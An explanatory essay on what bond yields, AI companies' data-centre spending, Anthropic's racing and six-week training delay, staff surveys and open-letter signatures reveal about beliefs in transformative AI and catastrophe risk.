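- *γ* is risk aversion, which also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same.
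- *σ* is the standard deviation of people's beliefs about long-run growth, and *T* is the number of years until the bond matures. People who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

Chow and colleagues used a simpler form that counts the chance of death as part of impatience and leaves out the last term. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would rise to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

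For a less extreme case, suppose investors expect growth of 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and see a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The rate on a 30-year bond is then 1% + 1% + 4% − 1.35%, or 4.65%. Faster expected growth and the risk of extinction add three percentage points to the rate, and uncertainty about growth offsets almost half of that increase.

Investors probably assign some probability to transformative AI rather than treating it as certain. Let *p* be the chance that AI makes money worthless, through either extinction or unlimited abundance, before a bond matures in *T* years. All else equal, buyers will pay only 1 − *p* times the usual price, which raises the annual yield by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

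| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Explosive growth that starts early enough reduces the value of a future dollar almost as much as extinction does. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would be about 190 times richer, and with *γ* at 1 a dollar would be worth about 1/190 as much to them. This is another case of state-dependent utility, but here the analyst has a formula for the drop in value.

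### The 2023 conclusion

At the end of 2022, 10-year and 30-year real yields in the United States were both 1.6%, up from below zero in March. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. None of the real rates that Chow and colleagues examined had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less.

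Anyone who thought bond markets were underestimating the chance of transformative AI arriving soon could borrow cheaply, for example to pay for AI safety work, or bet that real rates would rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mispricing would be worth at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Like shorting shares, a bet on rising rates helps a pessimist only if prices move early enough for them to use the gains.

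The claim about ten-year timelines is stronger than the one about 30-year timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years should add almost seven percentage points to the 10-year yield, and no rise close to that size was visible. But a 30% chance within 30 years should add only about 1.2 points to the 30-year yield. Even with no transformative AI, the simple equation predicts a real rate of 3%, which is 1.4 points above the actual yield at the end of 2022. That gap is larger than the 1.2-point effect, so we cannot use the equation to determine whether investors gave transformative AI a 30% chance or none.

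### Do rates really follow growth?

The argument also needs evidence that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Economists had struggled to find it, partly because most bonds pay fixed sums, so they had to estimate expected inflation and subtract it. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In a simple fit to these data, the 1.6% US yield corresponded to average growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, which is far from explosive.

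Only 20 to 40 years of data exist for each country, and most of the 10- and 20-year periods overlap, so there are few independent observations. Chow and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary bonds in 39 countries since 1954, comparing yields with growth without adjusting either for inflation, but they considered this weaker evidence.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the post, added better tests. It compared changes in real rates with changes in professional forecasters' growth expectations, and used inflation forecasts from 89 countries to calculate real rates on ordinary bonds. It also examined rates after bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. In all of these tests, faster expected growth went with higher real rates. The paper defines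 aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

Nobody has measured how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction. The evidence that Chow and colleagues considered best concerns individuals whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive could instead lower interest rates, because savings would be especially useful if it happened.

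The latest version of the paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (June 2026), keeps the main argument and reports that, across countries, medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. An appendix lists some models in which AI could speed up growth without raising rates, including a group in which growth brings new kinds of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had made a related objection, that economic growth can take different forms. If AI leads to treatments that no amount of money can buy today, people have a reason to save for them even if they expect to be rich.

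Chow and colleagues had already answered the objection that AI might benefit only a few people. Wealthy investors have more influence on bond markets, so if they expected to become even richer, they would want to save less, which would still push rates up. This reply is plausible only if the people who gain are also the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds.

### Real yields since January 2023

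The 30-year real yield has nearly doubled since the post appeared, from an average of 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.73% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. On August 20, the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such a sale since October 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). However, the Treasury stopped issuing the bonds soon after the 2001 sale and didn't resume until 2010.

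The 10-year real yield rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) and reached 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

Anyone who bet on rising rates in early 2023 has probably made a good profit. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment in 30 years costs about 37% less at a yield of 2.973% than at 1.42%. But yields rose for several reasons, so that profit doesn't show that investors now expect transformative AI.

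In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, Halperin said that the 30-year real yield, then 2.75%, was within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's expectations about AI. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to central banks' fight against inflation. He also said that investors' expectations of 5% growth would be hard to distinguish from expectations of 2% or 3% using interest rates, but that rates do rule out an expectation of explosive growth soon.

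Since then, Chinn (2026) has found in *Is It Real?* that the rise in 10-year Treasury yields between late February and late September was mostly in real yields. In the same week, Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributed a jump in yields to fear of inflation and strong economic data. Both can be right, since investors who fear inflation may expect the central bank to raise real rates to control it. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, pointed to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. Borrowing by AI companies can raise rates even if the buyers of their bonds don't expect transformative AI.

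*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, October 2026) reported that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. They considered inflation and government deficits the main causes. The 10-year real yield has risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% now. If the whole rise came from a growing fear or hope that AI would make money worthless within a decade, investors' probability of that outcome would have gone from zero to about 12%. If AI caused only a fifth of the rise, the figure would be under 3%.

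### Yields around the release of new models

The effect of AI is easier to isolate in the weeks when news about it arrived. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the weeks when major AI models were released. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's in November 2022 to GPT-5.2's in December 2025, and 16 of them were in 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most consistently ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

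On average, Treasury yields fell around these release dates. At some maturities they fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days beforehand. Early news about the models may explain this, since outside experts had tried at least some of them before the public could.

A release can also disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using a Metaculus question about when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test and tasks for a robot. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell substantially around those. It moved later around the other 13, where the changes in yields were small and could easily have been chance. The 10-year real yield also tended to fall more when the forecast moved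 further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in the 15 trading days on either side of a release.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from Chow and colleagues' argument. If faster progress makes either explosive growth or extinction more likely, it should raise real yields.

#### Could it be chance?

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall around 30 dates could be luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a *permutation test*. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, measured the change in yields around those days, and repeated this 5,000 times. If AI releases had no connection with yields, the change around the real dates should be typical of the changes around the random ones.

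They did not. For 10-year Treasury bonds, the probability of a result at least as extreme was below 1% in the shorter window, which covers 15 trading days before and after each release, and about 4% in the longer window, which covers 30 days on each side. Testing many bonds makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculated a combined probability for each window, which was 3.9% for the shorter and 13.2% for the longer. For the releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier, the figures were 0.7% and 4.0%.

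The permutation test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, which isn't quite true if one company rushes out a release in response to another's. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that keeps the actual pattern of release dates and shifts the whole yield record backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they dropped the releases after early July 2025. The combined probabilities for all releases rose to 8% and 15%. For the releases that brought the Metaculus date closer, they were 3% and 12%.

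The evidence for a fall in the weeks around a release is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker. GPT-4 and Claude were released on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have distorted the results, but leaving out any single date made little difference. The pattern also held, at least for longer bonds, after adjusting for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

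Earlier versions used fewer releases. Andrews and Farboodi first circulated the paper in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. That September, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reprinted an abstract that covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The two answers are compatible, because yields can respond to AI news, which suggests that investors are paying attention, and still be too low to suggest that investors think transformative AI is likely soon.

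#### From a fall in yields to a belief

Andrews and Farboodi used a model based on the equation above to infer beliefs from the fall. The yields on bonds of different maturities imply the rate investors would accept today for lending money between, say, 10 and 15 years from now. In the model, greater uncertainty about growth lowers such rates more for periods further in the future, while a change in expected growth or in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome changes them all equally. Around the releases, these distant real rates fell by similar amounts, about 0.098 percentage points, so uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall.

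The rest of the equation then gives

*γ* × (fall in expected growth) + (fall in the chance of an extreme outcome) = 0.098 points.

If *γ* is 2, an average release could have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year without changing the chance of an extreme outcome, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points without changing expected growth. Any mixture that satisfies the equation fits equally well. An extreme outcome here means either an existential disaster or such abundance that money no longer matters, so even in the second case we could not tell whether investors had become less afraid or less hopeful.

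These numbers look small individually, but over all 30 releases they would add up to 1.47 points less growth a year, or 2.93 points less yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The second total is possible only if investors started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which is about 26% over a decade. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. Real yields also rose over the period as a whole, so other influences outweighed any effect of the releases.

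A separate check suggests that a change in the probability of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. Such an outcome would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS with the same maturity date worthless together, so if only its probability had changed, their prices would have moved in the same proportion. Instead, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS, perhaps because investors expected lower inflation.

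### Other explanations for the falls

It would be strange if better AI made investors expect slower growth. Economists have suggested several ways that good news about AI could raise expected growth and still lower yields on safe bonds.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances, because tax revenue would rise relative to its debts. Treasury bonds would then be safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on them even if the value they place on future money didn't change.

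Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, starts from the fact that people own different assets. If AI replaces most human labour, the gains go to owners of shares and other risky investments, while people who depend on wages may become poorer. Workers who fear this will want safe savings, and their demand lowers the safe interest rate. In the model, this rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

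A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because richer households will control more of the AI labour. Wealth is therefore valuable beyond the income it produces, and lenders want compensation for giving up its use. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

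Ricardo Caballero's explanation is a savings glut. An AI boom makes the rich richer, and they save a larger share of what they have. Their extra savings push interest rates down, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's 2026 explanation, this doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

| Explanation | Effect of good AI news on safe yields | What it explains | What it struggles with |
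|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth or extinction weakens saving (Chow and colleagues) | Up | Higher real rates when people expect faster growth | Falls around releases |
| Safer government debt (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | Down | Falls in both ordinary Treasury yields and TIPS yields | Corporate bond yields fell too |
| Workers seek safety (Maresca, 2026) | Slightly down | Falls in government and corporate yields despite hopes of growth | No clear rise in share prices |
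| Competition for wealth (Maresca, 2025) | Up | Some of the rise in real yields since 2023 | Falls around releases |
| Savings glut (Caballero) | Down | Falls in yields during an AI boom | No clear rise in share prices |

The evidence that government debt did not become safer is suggestive but not decisive. The cost of insuring against a US government default barely changed around AI releases. If only Treasury bonds had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened after good news about AI, but it widened around the disappointing releases instead. But the same news could also have made some companies' bonds safer, which would hide the effect.

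Maresca's 2026 model and Caballero's savings glut both depend on AI news making some investors richer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around the releases. This is some evidence against both explanations, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so gains in their value would not have shown up directly in the index or in Nvidia's share price.

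None of these explanations predicts that good news lowers yields while bad news leaves them unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. The average probability on another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, rose by 1.3 points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. A release might disappoint people who hoped for a robot next year and still make them more confident about AI in the long run.

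Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of the paper and found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only the developer can run or modify freely, and rose around the release of open models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Andrews and Farboodi's results are consistent with this, because the falls they found became less statistically significant when they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

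A simple link between faster AI and lower yields can't explain Björkegren's result. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate profits and open ones to spread the benefits. That would fit explanations based on who gains from AI, but would be harder to reconcile with a general fall in fear of extinction, unless investors also think open models are more dangerous.

### Why a yield does not give one probability

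The interest-rate equation has several unknowns and only one observed result. Suppose the 30-year real yield rises by half a percentage point and *γ* is 2. The yearly chance of extinction may have risen by half a point, or expected growth by a quarter of a point. Alternatively, investors may have been certain about growth before and now expect a full point more of it, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so that their extra caution cancels most of the effect. If the standard deviation were about 1.8 points instead, the yield would not move, despite the large change in investors' beliefs about AI.

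A market price also isn't any one person's belief. People with more money influence it more, and Vanguard's clients showed that many investors change their portfolios little when their forecasts change. Some large buyers of government bonds, such as central banks and pension funds, have reasons to own them that are unrelated to their forecasts.

An observer can still report a range, as Manski recommends. Suppose the 10-year real yield would be between 1% and 3% if nobody expected transformative AI. The yield of 2.91% is then consistent with a probability of zero to about 17% that AI will make money worthless within ten years. If demand for safe assets is holding the yield down by one percentage point, the upper limit rises to about 25%. A probability of 50% would require something to be holding the yield down by five to seven percentage points.

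In Maresca's 2026 model, AI might hold yields down substantially if investors expect fast growth with very unequal gains. Expecting sudden extinction would not have a similar effect, because no one would be left to benefit from safe savings. Low real yields are therefore better evidence that investors don't expect imminent extinction than that they don't expect rapid growth.

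## What AI companies' spending and conduct imply

AI companies' spending on data centres ought to be better evidence than bond yields of what well-informed people expect, at least about profits. The few executives who decide to build the data centres spend most of their time on AI, and their companies lose a lot of money if demand is lower than expected. Bond yields reflect the decisions of millions of savers, many of whom never think about AI.

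Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply revealed preference to the five companies that do most of this building: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent about $150 billion a year on buildings and equipment in 2022 and 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The 2026 forecast of $755 billion comes mostly from the companies themselves. None of them had issued a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and revenue targets.

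### From spending to a productivity jump

A company should keep buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% real return on AI equipment and that the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, so the last dollar's worth has to bring in 40 cents a year. In symbols,

*α*(*z*/*K*)^(1−*α*) = *r* + *δ*,

where *K* is the amount of equipment, *z* is the AI sector's productivity, *α* is the share of output that goes to owners of equipment (one third), *r* is the required return and *δ* is the yearly loss of value. The left side is what one more dollar of equipment earns, which falls as companies buy more. If *r* and *δ* stay the same, *z*/*K* must stay the same too. Companies that want *m* times as much equipment must therefore believe that productivity is *m* times as high.

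The spending figures then determine *m*:

1. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090, or $2,452 billion.
3. In the first year they replace a quarter of the old equipment and expand to *m* times as much. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new total. This costs 620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 0.75*m*).
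4. Setting that cost equal to $2,452 billion gives *m* ≈ 2.69.

The companies would end up with about $1,670 billion of equipment, which would have to earn about $670 billion a year. The 2.69 is the productivity jump that managers must believe in if they expect the spending to break even, though they could be wrong about it.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Without the 2027 estimate, the same method gives a jump of about 2.0. A jump of about 2.2 would be enough if the required return had fallen from 15% to 10% because investors had become keener on AI, although Wachter and Wachter think the required return is more likely to have risen. The formula also puts the whole expansion in 2024, whereas actual spending grows every year. Wachter and Wachter calculate in their slides that moving the expansion to the end of the period would raise the jump to between 3.4 and 5.0.

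Even a 2.7-fold jump falls far short of transformative AI. It would raise the AI sector's share of American output from about 3% to about 8%. GDP would be roughly 5% higher by 2030 than without AI, or less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. Someone who expected AI to be only a very successful business could have approved all of this spending.

### The assumed coin tosses

The larger growth figures in the paper depend on further jumps, each as big as the first. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than deriving it from the companies' spending, and they cite the wide spread of expert and Metaculus forecasts in support.

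| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by about 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

With these probabilities, the average gain is about 26% of GDP. If the yearly chance of a further jump were 10% instead, the average would be about 8.5%, and the model would fit the spending from 2024 to 2027 equally well. Only the paper's 2.7 can therefore serve as an independent check on stated forecasts, since the 50% partly rests on such forecasts.

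The abstract's range of 5 to 58 percentage points matches the paper's main results, but the introduction gives about 40 for the top scenario. Wachter and Wachter get 58 by assuming that companies have finished building everything the last jump would justify. Elsewhere they assume that companies close only a third of the gap each year, which may explain the lower figure.

The long-run growth of about 7% a year in Wachter and Wachter's abstract comes from share prices. They work out how fast dividends must grow to justify the level of the S&P 500, then choose a long-run chance of further jumps, 4% a year, that makes the AI sector grow at that rate. The abstract also gives a rise of about three percentage points in the extra return that investors require from shares, but that figure applies only in a limiting case where AI has become the whole economy. With AI's share of output held at the levels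 in the table, the rise is at most 0.6 points for the same degree of risk aversion.

### Other reasons to build

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. In that case the spending would still reveal what managers believe, but the belief would be a bad forecast.

Option value is a bigger problem for the inference. A data centre takes years to plan and connect to the power grid, so a company may build early to be ready for a breakthrough it considers only possible. The model allows for this, because a higher chance of a jump next year raises the amount of equipment worth owning now. If managers saw a 50% chance each year of a second jump as large as the first, then by the paper's formula a first jump of about 1.9 would justify the same equipment as a jump of 2.7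 does without that chance. The same spending could therefore reflect either confidence in a large advance that has already happened, or a smaller advance and a good chance of another.

Managers also mostly spend other people's money. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and returns $30 billion if demand booms and nothing otherwise. An owner should build it only if the chance of a boom is above one third. A manager who would gain $20 million from success and lose $5 million from failure would approve it if the chance were above 5/25, or 20%. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. The buyers presumably expect large profits, but how Anthropic spends their money is weaker evidence of what its executives would risk with their own.

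### What labs pay their models to practise

A company's purchases may reveal more about its beliefs than its total spending does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for *training environments*, in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that these purchases would be pointless if models could learn on the job as people do, because a model could then pick up Excel when it needed it. He concluded that the companies expected their models to go on generalising poorly, and that AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work, was therefore not imminent. He expected it within a decade or two.

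Patel considered two replies. The first was that the environments would help to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. He answered that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, yet the companies were paying to teach that sort of skill. The second was that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools but thought that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He had met a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was present said that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel argued that a human biologist doesn't need a new training programme each time a laboratory prepares its slides differently.

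A better reply is that buying training environments can make sense even for a lab that expects human-like learners soon. Suppose an environment costs $1 million and brings in $100,000 a month from customers who want a model that is good at Excel. The lab would recover its money in ten months, so it should buy the environment even if it expects human-like learners in two years, or if it is unsure and wants a product to sell in the meantime. Practising many different tasks might also teach a model to learn new ones faster, in which case the environments would help produce a general learner.

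As a hypothetical example, if 95% of labs that expected slow generalisation would buy environments, and 80% of labs that expected fast generalisation would too, then a purchase favours the slow expectation by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The share of a lab's research budget spent on narrow skills would be more informative than whether it bought any environments.

A year later, the argument looks like a weak guide to the speed of AI progress. AI has since produced major new results in mathematics and cryptography, and it is noticeably accelerating research at the leading American labs. But Patel had expected models to become impressive quickly and useful more slowly, and nothing has yet refuted his view that usefulness would come more slowly. AI can't yet do 95% of knowledge work, so his forecast for AGI is still open. The companies may have been right to buy the environments whether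 or not they expected to need them for long.

### Racing at a believed risk of 50%

Competition can make spending a less reliable guide to belief. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz: when the winner of a research race takes the whole market, companies together invest more than would be best for them as a group. Each of the five companies may be building for customers that only one of them can win, so their plans may not all be able to succeed. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so in a race for customers, managers would still need to believe in a large advance to justify the spending.

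A race also makes it hard to infer how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Suppose two firms, A and B, can each race to build powerful AI or hold back. Both believe that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if neither races, 40% if one does and 50% if both do. If the world survives, a firm that races alone gains 100 and its rival gains 10. Otherwise each gains 50. A catastrophe costs each firm 100. Their expected payoffs are:

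| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 42.5, B 42.5 | A −34, B 20 |
| **A races** | A 20, B −34 | A −25, B −25 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do. If it expects B to race, racing gives A −25, which is better than the −34 from holding back. Both firms can therefore end up racing even though each thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe and would much prefer that neither raced.

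An observer who ignored B and assumed that A would get nothing by holding back would think racing is worthwhile only if 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 100*p*. The observer would then infer that A's belief is below one third, when it is actually 50%. A's choice depends on how much danger its own racing adds, which is 10 percentage points if B is racing anyway and 35 if B is not.

The payoffs also depend on how much weight a firm gives to a catastrophe. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a firm that served only their financial interests might assign a catastrophe a payoff of zero. Racing would then have the higher expected payoff whatever B did, at 60 against 47.5 if B held back and 25 against 6 if B raced.

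### Anthropic's warnings and its conduct

Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors, so critics have watched closely to see whether it acts accordingly. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They pointed out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

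This could mean that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their warnings, or that they believe them and race anyway, as both firms do in the table. The second possibility would hardly reassure the signatories, who object to the racing whatever the motive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that a leading company can get rivals to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its continued work suggests only that its leaders have not reached that conclusion.

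RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offers some rough numbers for this position. He recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the probability of doom at 15–25%. Suppose Amodei thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then double the risk, so even a person who cared only about survival should continue. Another commenter guesses that Amodei thinks the risk is under 1% if Anthropic gets there first. Anthropic's conduct fits either figure, because it depends on how much riskier Amodei thinks it would be for someone else to get there first. A rival could reason the same way. If two companies each think that things have an 80% chance of going well if they win and 60% if the other does, both will race, though at most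 one of them can be right.

Critics dispute the assumption that others will race regardless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to stay in front induces its rivals to race as well. If so, Anthropic's racing helps create the conditions that make it look sensible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. People who agree about the danger can favour opposite policies because they disagree about how competitors would respond.

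#### Contracts and a six-week delay

In one contract with Amazon, Anthropic committed to buying five gigawatts of computing capacity, which would cost over $60 billion to build at Wachter and Wachter's figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for its computing even though its customers can leave at any time.

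These contracts are fairly good evidence that Anthropic expects demand to keep growing. Suppose a company promises to pay $100 billion for computing that will earn $150 billion if demand grows as planned and $50 billion if it doesn't. This makes sense only if the company thinks the planned growth is more than 50% likely, or expects its creditors to bear part of the loss. But the contracts aren't evidence about whether Anthropic expects extinction, because it would never have to pay a bill that fell due afterwards, just as Yudkowsky would never have to pay his debt to Caplan.

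By contrast, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously, since leaders who thought them negligible would have little reason to wait.

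Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic lost by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. RogerDearnaley noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal pause between models. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not a few weeks, so the benefit of the delay may be small too. Anthropic may also make up for some of the loss through good publicity, since critics had just called the company unsafe. The delay makes it somewhat more likely that the warnings are sincere, but it is compatible with a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe.

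### What the staff say

Anthropic's staff have also made explicit forecasts, which an observer can compare with the company's conduct. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal poll and a survey of American adults, both from August. In these, 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

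Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. According to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median implied GDP growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for American adults. The staff median is about three times the total gain that Wachter and Wachter infer from the five companies' spending, and it would occur in a single year. Even Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario adds an average of only 8.3% a year.

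Amodei's statements also imply more growth than the spending does. He has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by roughly 2028, which Wachter and Wachter interpret as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers producing $175,000 each, or $52 trillion a year. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its size at the end of 2027, which means growing by a factor of 2.7 roughly three more times.

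In a February interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing for someone with his timelines. Buying less than a forecast seems to justify does not prove that the forecast is insincere. A company that signs contracts for 2028 could go bankrupt if the customers arrive in 2029, so it may sensibly plan for slower growth than it expects. Chips and electricity are also in limited supply. And most of the spending that Wachter and Wachter studied was by other companies, whose executives may not share Amodei's views.

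The survey is a poor comparison for Anthropic's warnings because it covered AI's abilities and economic effects but not the chance of catastrophe. Park adds that the 1,334 staff who answered came from every department and that their answers are not the company's official forecast. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

A company doesn't have a single probability belief. Its employees can disagree with the executives who make the decisions, as their open letters sometimes show, and the executives can disagree with each other. Suppose five directors put the chance of an AI boom at 5%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and vote on a data centre that is worth building only if that chance is above 25%. They approve it by three votes to two. From the approval, an observer could infer that at least three directors put the chance above 25%, if they all voted on their beliefs.

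## What signatures, campaigns and choices of objection reveal

An open letter shows which individuals support it, unlike a company's decision to build a data centre. But signing takes a minute and often has no consequences for the signer, and people sign the same letter for different reasons. A likelihood ratio is therefore more useful than a threshold probability for interpreting a signature.

Suppose 30% of AI researchers who put the risk of catastrophe above 10% sign a letter, and 10% of other researchers do. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3. An observer who began with even odds that a researcher puts the risk above 10% should be 75% confident after seeing the signature. If concerns about jobs or misinformation raise the share of other researchers who sign to 20%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the observer should be only 60% confident.

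| Other researchers who sign | Likelihood ratio of a signature | Confidence after a signature, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Confidence after no signature, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 47% |
| 30% | 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |

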